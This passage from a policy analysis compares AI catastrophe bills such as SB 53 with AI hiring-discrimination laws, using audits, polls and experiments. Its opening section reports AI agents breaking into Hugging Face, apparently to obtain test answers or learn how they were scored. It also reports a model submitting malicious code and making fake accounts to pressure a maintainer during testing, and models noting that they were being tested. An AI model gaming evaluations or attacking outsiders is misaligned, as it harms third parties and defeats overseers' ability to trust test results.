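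Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated in August and thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. Neither goal required anyone to want to harm the outside company that the agents attacked.

A second incident that month involved a model from a different developer, Anthropic. While the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Claude Mythos 5, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. It had given the model internet access and switched off the safeguards against hacking, so ordinary users would not have faced the same system. But when the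 institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked no less often. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes it harder to know how they would behave outside tests.

The institute's cyber tests measure what models can do when asked to attack. On 1 December it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded, and no model had beaten even the institute's smaller and weaker test network until April. The December test had no active defenders, OpenAI's safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result is strong evidence of ability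 under those conditions, but it doesn't show how often a criminal using the public version would succeed against a company that was defending itself.

None of these events came close to SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. No other publicly known event had met it by early December 2026. No injuries were reported at Hugging Face, and neither company reported losses near $1 billion.

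SB 53 also specifies how a model must cause the harm, and the critics' position looks weaker on this point. Two of the listed routes, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model's escape from its developer's control, describe the July break-in fairly well. Whether such conduct could do thousands of times more damage remains speculative. The break-in makes that easier to believe, since an agent that can enter a technology company's systems might also enter a hospital's or a power company's, but it involved five datasets, which is far less harm than 50 deaths. These incidents also provide no evidence about biological or chemical weapons, the other main concern of frontier bills.

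The threshold can also make harm from decision software look smaller than it is. The health-care algorithm was one of a type that affected millions of patients, and some of the patients it passed over may have become seriously ill. Their cases would have been spread over years and many hospitals, and no researcher seems to have counted them. A single large disaster is easier to recognise than the same number of injuries among people who never learn that software was involved.

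California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, claiming that it had misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. He called the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. It is unclear how serious most of the incidents were.

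OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singled out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If he is right about the other labs, the problem extends further than the lawsuit suggests. He also pointed to the technical reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. The company can make this defence without denying that its models misbehaved. The court has not ruled on Bonta's allegations.

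Bonta relied on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. Neither requires a mass-casualty event. He wants court orders changing OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. It could also count violations in other ways, such as by the number of customers misled. For a company of OpenAI's size, the court orders would probably matter more than the penalties.

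### Whether New York City's law reduced discrimination

Even good evidence of harm does not show that a particular law will reduce it. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, is the longest-running test of a discrimination law for hiring software. An employer that uses a covered tool must hire an independent auditor every year to calculate impact ratios by race and sex, and must publish a summary and notify applicants. The law does not forbid the employer to use a tool that fails the four-fifths rule.

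For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does so. If two companies used the same résumé scorer, one could avoid the audit required of the other by saying that its managers gave more weight to interviews. The coalition behind AB 2930 had objected to a similar loophole in that bill's original wording.

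The audits that employers did publish are often poor. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find, 116 in all, for *Auditing the Audits* (2025). (Gerchick works for the American Civil Liberties Union, whose California affiliate had opposed AB 2930.) In 53 percent of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. *Null Compliance* found that nearly all the results were above 0.8, which can also be true because a single audit contains many ratios. An audit with one low ratio out of 20 counts toward the 53 percent, although 95 percent of its ratios are satisfactory.

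Missing data make even the satisfactory ratios uncertain. In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. If a tool passes 50 of 100 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, its impact ratio is 0.9. But if it also rejected 20 people of unknown race and all of them were Black, the pass rate for Black applicants would be 45 out of 120, or 37.5 percent, and the ratio would fall to 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues found that under this kind of extreme assumption, 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8. If the missing applicants had the same racial mix as the others, the figure would be 28 percent. At least one auditor tested a tool on scores from a random-number generator, so that test could not measure how the tool treats real applicants.

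An auditor may also combine data from several employers that use the same tool. This kind of averaging hid the disparities at pymetrics, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors examine each position separately. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), a study of Barcelona's public employment agency, found that overall figures also hid disparities between women and men. An audit limited to who registered and who was hired would have found no statistically significant difference, since women were 51.5 percent of the people registered with the agency and 49.8 percent of those hired. But for full-time jobs, the agency shortlisted women at only about 76 percent of the rate for men, and there were pay gaps within 15 of 20 sectors.

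Enforcement was weak as well. The New York State Comptroller audited how the city's consumer and worker protection department enforced the law over the two years to June 2025. The department reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, whereas the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied on complaints but received very few. One reason may be that operators on the city's hotline misdirected callers. When auditors called about hiring software, operators sent 75 percent of the calls to the wrong place. The department has agreed to make most of the changes the Comptroller recommended.

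Local Law 144 may still have had an effect despite these findings. An employer might have dropped a biased tool to avoid publishing a bad result, and nobody outside the company would know. But researchers cannot tell whether discrimination fell, because there is no reliable record of which employers used what software before or after the law. This is uncomfortable for supporters of discrimination bills, since companies resist audit requirements more than any other part of those bills.

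This evidence is weaker against the broader bills. AB 2930 and Colorado's original law also covered the companies that build the tools, and AB 2930 would have barred tools with an unaddressed risk of discrimination. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) explains that Illinois now forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect in decisions about jobs. That rule addresses the harm directly, but it took effect only in January 2026, and the state has postponed its detailed rules on telling workers when an employer uses AI. SB 53 is just as new. It was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but we can't tell from one incident how many others the law may have prevented.

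New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated tools affect employees. To find out whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination, the city would need a list of the tools employers use, which that law never required them to provide.

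## Experiments and surveys on whether one concern displaces the other

Critics who say that fear of catastrophe distracts from discrimination may mean that people who read about human extinction worry less about biased software. They may also mean that researchers and funders have moved from AI ethics to AI safety, or that legislators gave frontier bills time they would otherwise have given to discrimination bills. These claims can be true or false independently. Experiments have directly tested the claim about the public. Studies of researchers have measured something related to the second claim, but not the claim itself, and there is even less evidence about legislators.

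### Headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each sample was balanced by ideology and gender, and nobody took part twice.

One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short opening text. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

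In February, participants then rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various harms. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this "capability" question mixed up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be. In May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions. The table shows how the extinction headlines affected the ratings.

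| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
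| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

*P* is the chance of seeing an effect at least as large as the one measured if the headlines did nothing, and researchers usually call a result significant if *P* is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments. With that many tests, some results will look significant by luck, so they adjusted the *P* values upwards.

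Six of the seven effects on immediate harm are positive, whereas they should be negative if the headlines distracted people. The only significant effect, from February, is that reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of immediate harm.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly missed significance after the adjustment and was the largest effect on any of the ten-point scales. It did not recur in June, when the true effect was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. But the two experiments differed. Half of the May participants were British, and each May participant rated one randomly chosen statement about immediate harm, whereas June participants rated all of them. The fall may have been due to chance, but it is a reason to run another experiment with British participants.

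The treatment was also mild. Five headlines raised the rating of existential harm by 0.28 points in February, about 7 percent of the scale's range. A change this small is unlikely to produce a large shift in the other concern, and the experiment cannot show what years of such coverage would do.

The experiment is also limited because its control group saw no headlines. When an editor runs a story about extinction, it may replace a story about a biased hiring tool, so readers see the first story and miss the second. Comparing the people who read about extinction with those who read about immediate harms would come closer to measuring that loss.

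The study's title is therefore a little stronger than its evidence. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That conclusion is fair if the claim is that a few headlines make readers stop caring about bias, but the critics were mostly talking about regulators and companies.

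Independent replications are hard to find. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied a related question, which messages make the public want AI governed. They concluded that warnings of extinction had not produced sustained mobilisation, and found that concern rose more when messages dealt with nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. If they are right, warnings of extinction are too weak to have drawn much of the public away from other concerns. But their summary does not list discrimination among the nearer harms, so their work does not show that messages about it would mobilise people better.

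### Who worries about what

Surveys can show how common each worry is, and whether advocacy groups share the priorities of the people they speak for. The most useful one is YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), which asked the same 2,177 adult American citizens about both worries in February and March 2026. The questions were about the effects of "technology" on discrimination and the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race, so neither was specifically about AI. The table shows the share of each group who were very concerned.

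| | Discrimination | End of the human race |
|---|---|---|
| All | 26% | 14% |
| White | 23% | 14% |
| Black | 43% | 18% |
| Hispanic | 30% | 15% |
| Women | 30% | 13% |
| Men | 23% | 16% |
| Family income under $50,000 | 32% | 17% |
| Family income of $100,000 or more | 20% | 13% |
| Democrats | 38% | 16% |
| Republicans | 15% | 13% |

Every group was more concerned about discrimination than extinction, but the gap ranged from 2 points among Republicans to 25 among Black respondents. YouGov asked a random part of the sample about discrimination, including only 164 Black respondents, so the 43 percent figure for Black respondents has a margin of error of about 10 points. The difference between Black and white respondents on discrimination is still too large to be explained by chance, but their four-point difference on extinction could be due to chance.

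These figures suggest that civil-rights groups reflect their constituents fairly well when they put discrimination first. Women and people with low incomes, whom groups such as Equal Rights Advocates and Legal Aid at Work serve, were more worried about discrimination than other respondents. But among the general public, discrimination ranked 20th of the 25 effects of technology on YouGov's list by the share who were very concerned, far behind misinformation at 63 percent and personal privacy at 54 percent.

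The same survey does not suggest that these groups' constituents are indifferent to catastrophe. In it, 44 percent of Black respondents and 46 percent of Hispanic respondents were at least somewhat concerned about a technology ending the human race, compared with 40 percent of white respondents. In an earlier poll, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), YouGov asked 1,128 people to name up to three likely causes of human extinction. Robots or AI were named by 16 percent of white, 17 percent of Black and 20 percent of Hispanic respondents. Neither poll supports the idea that extinction is mainly a white person's worry. But frontier bills mostly concern smaller disasters, such as a cyberattack that does a billion dollars of damage, which neither poll covered.

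YouGov's figures also offer weak evidence against displacement. Black respondents, poorer respondents and Democrats were more concerned about both discrimination and the end of humanity. If people had a fixed amount of worry, groups more concerned about one should be less concerned about the other. The evidence is weak because the published tables do not show whether the individuals concerned about one were also concerned about the other. YouGov reports that 70 percent of Democrats and 44 percent of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned about discrimination, and that 46 and 37 percent were at least somewhat concerned about the end of humanity. Women are a partial exception, since they were more often very concerned about discrimination than men but slightly less often very concerned about extinction.

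The Leadership Conference, a national coalition of civil-rights groups, published *New Poll Shows Overwhelming Support for Policies Preventing AI Discrimination and Bias* (2026) and used the results to urge a Democratic commission on AI to back comprehensive legislation. The online poll surveyed 1,000 adults in May 2026, with extra samples of 100 people from each of four minority groups. Three quarters of all respondents wanted companies to prove that AI used in decisions about jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate, including 81 percent of Black, 75 percent of white, 69 percent of Latino and 63 percent of Asian American respondents. Overall, 66 percent supported testing for bias before use, which was the poll's closest question to AB 2930's impact assessments.

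These results show that the coalition's demands are popular, including among people who expect AI to help them. Of that group, 81 percent wanted companies to supply the proof. The results don't show whether the public ranks discrimination above catastrophe, because the published questions don't mention catastrophe. The wording also helps the coalition, since few people will tell a pollster that they favour discrimination.

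Black Americans' concern about discrimination does not seem to come from a more negative view of AI in general. *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, in which 35 percent of Black adults expected AI's impact on society over the next 20 years to be negative, compared with 43 percent of white adults, 36 percent of Hispanic adults and 24 percent of English-speaking Asian adults. A majority of each group thought AI was advancing too quickly.

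Worry about AI is also a poor predictor of what voters will press politicians to do. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, described a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. If so few voters prioritize AI of any kind, the issues they do prioritize are more likely than frontier bills to displace a discrimination bill.

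### Two fields that rarely work together

The second version of the distraction claim concerns AI researchers. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 contained only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both.

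They then looked at co-authorship among researchers with at least two papers in the set. Of all collaborations, 83.1 percent were between people in the same field. The share was 73.5 percent for collaborations involving a safety researcher and 68.2 percent for those involving an ethics researcher. The overall share is higher than either because a collaboration between the fields counts once in the overall figure but is included in both fields' figures. For example, 100 collaborations within safety, 77 within ethics and 36 between them would produce roughly these shares, with 177 of 213 in the same field overall, 100 of 136 for safety and 77 of 113 for ethics.

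The divide is real, but Roytburg and Miller's method exaggerates it by labelling authors according to the papers they have written. When two people write a safety paper together, that paper makes both more likely to be labelled as safety authors, so the method itself creates some of the agreement between co-authors. Also, 51 percent of authors with two or more papers had both safety and ethics keywords in their work, and it is unclear how they are counted in the 83.1 percent.

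Roytburg and Miller's evidence that a few people connect the two fields is weaker than it looks. The best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers, but the figure was still 86.4 percent when Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels. Most of this concentration therefore reflects how academic networks generally look. It is more telling that only 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher could be linked within five steps, compared with 21.5 percent with shuffled labels.

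References are a useful second measure, because researchers can ignore each other's work even when they share a department. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined 3,555 papers, half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from safety publications and laboratories. Seventy-five percent of the ethics papers and 60 percent of the safety papers never referred to the other field. A language model scored how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined that field's ideas with its own, and the researchers checked 272 papers by hand. On these scores, 95.4 percent of the papers counted as "disengagement". Only 32 papers attacked the other field's whole approach, and ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to do so.

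Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scores cannot distinguish refusal from omission. A paper on bias in mortgage lending that never mentions rogue AI gets the lowest engagement score whether its author refused to discuss the subject or had no reason to. Similarly, a civil-rights group's absence from the list of SB 1047's supporters does not show whether the group deliberately avoided the bill or had no reason to take a position on it.

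Neither study tests displacement. Two fields can produce few joint papers without one taking money from the other, as with cardiology and cancer research. Separation may even protect a field, because fields that rely on different funders compete less for money. Roytburg and Miller describe the argument that safety research diverts talent and money from present harms, but say explicitly that they are not judging it.

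Testing whether AI safety funding displaces AI ethics funding would require tracking both over time and defining what counts as a loss. For example, a country might spend $10 million a year on ethics and $2 million on safety, then $12 million and $20 million five years later. The ethics share would fall from 83 to 38 percent even though ethics funding had grown. Ethics researchers would have lost funding only if they would have received more than $12 million had safety research never grown. Researchers could partly answer this by checking whether funders that took up safety cut their ethics grants compared with similar funders that did not, or whether universities converted ethics posts into safety posts.

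Experts' stated concerns do not suggest that catastrophe has displaced all other risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three areas of risk, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, but only 26.8 percent chose them, followed by centralised power at 23.5 percent and disinformation at 22.1 percent. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 percent. However, a single survey cannot show what the same experts would have chosen before interest in catastrophe surged.

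### Committee time and lobbying budgets

The critics most wanted to reach legislators, and their case about legislators rests largely on impressions, such as CalMatters' judgement that SB 1047 got more attention than any other AI bill of 2024. Counts of bills, articles and hours of hearings would be better evidence, but they are easy to misread. Introducing a bill takes a legislator little effort, and Gounardes and Bores put their names to both discrimination and frontier bills in New York. If a newspaper published 20 articles on discrimination bills one year, and 20 on discrimination bills and 60 on frontier bills the next, the discrimination bills' share of its coverage would fall from 100 to 25 percent even though the number of articles about them stayed the same.

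Hearing time is more limited, since a committee can't spend the same hour on two bills. But an hour not spent on one of these AI bills might have gone to a bill about data brokers or children's apps rather than to the other AI bill. A direct trade-off was most likely in Bauer-Kahan's office, because she was handling both AB 2930 and SB 1047 in June 2024. Her calendar for that month would be better evidence of a trade-off than any count of headlines.

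California enacted SB 53 in 2025 and left AB 1018 pending, but the two bills differed in too many other ways for this to be a good test of whether one concern displaces the other. AB 1018 had far more opponents and might well have stalled without SB 53. Both kinds of bill had failed the year before. Colorado's legislature weakened its discrimination law, which shows that such a law can lose most of its force without a competing frontier bill. The Colorado case does not show that frontier bills made no difference in California.

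A fairer test would compare changes across many states. Suppose ten legislatures take up their first frontier bill in 2025 and ten similar ones do not, and that committees in both groups spent an average of six hours on discrimination bills in 2024. If the average in 2025 falls to four hours in the states with frontier bills and five in the others, something else, perhaps pressure from Washington, probably accounts for one hour of the two-hour drop, and the frontier bills might account for the other. This comparison could still mislead, because frontier bills tend to appear in states with large technology industries, whose lobbyists also fight discrimination bills. A researcher would need several years of records from before the frontier bills to check that the two groups of states had followed similar trends.

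Attention to one concern could also help the other. A committee that hires a technical adviser for a frontier bill can use the same adviser on a discrimination bill, and legislators who have learned what an audit involves from one bill may find the other easier to follow.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are not a substitute for this research. A participant can rate both bias and extinction as serious concerns, but a foundation that gives $1 million to a safety group cannot give the same $1 million to a legal-aid group, however worried its directors remain about bias. The participants were also members of the public, who were not dividing a budget or setting an agenda. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, similarly concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens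 to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible, which could happen even if every voter's concern stayed the same.

The experiments weaken the case that frontier bills might have hurt discrimination bills by changing public opinion. If stories about extinction had made voters care less about biased software, legislators who follow public opinion would have had less reason to regulate it. Frontier bills could still have hurt discrimination bills without affecting voters, for example by changing which meetings a lobbyist asked for in the last week of a session.
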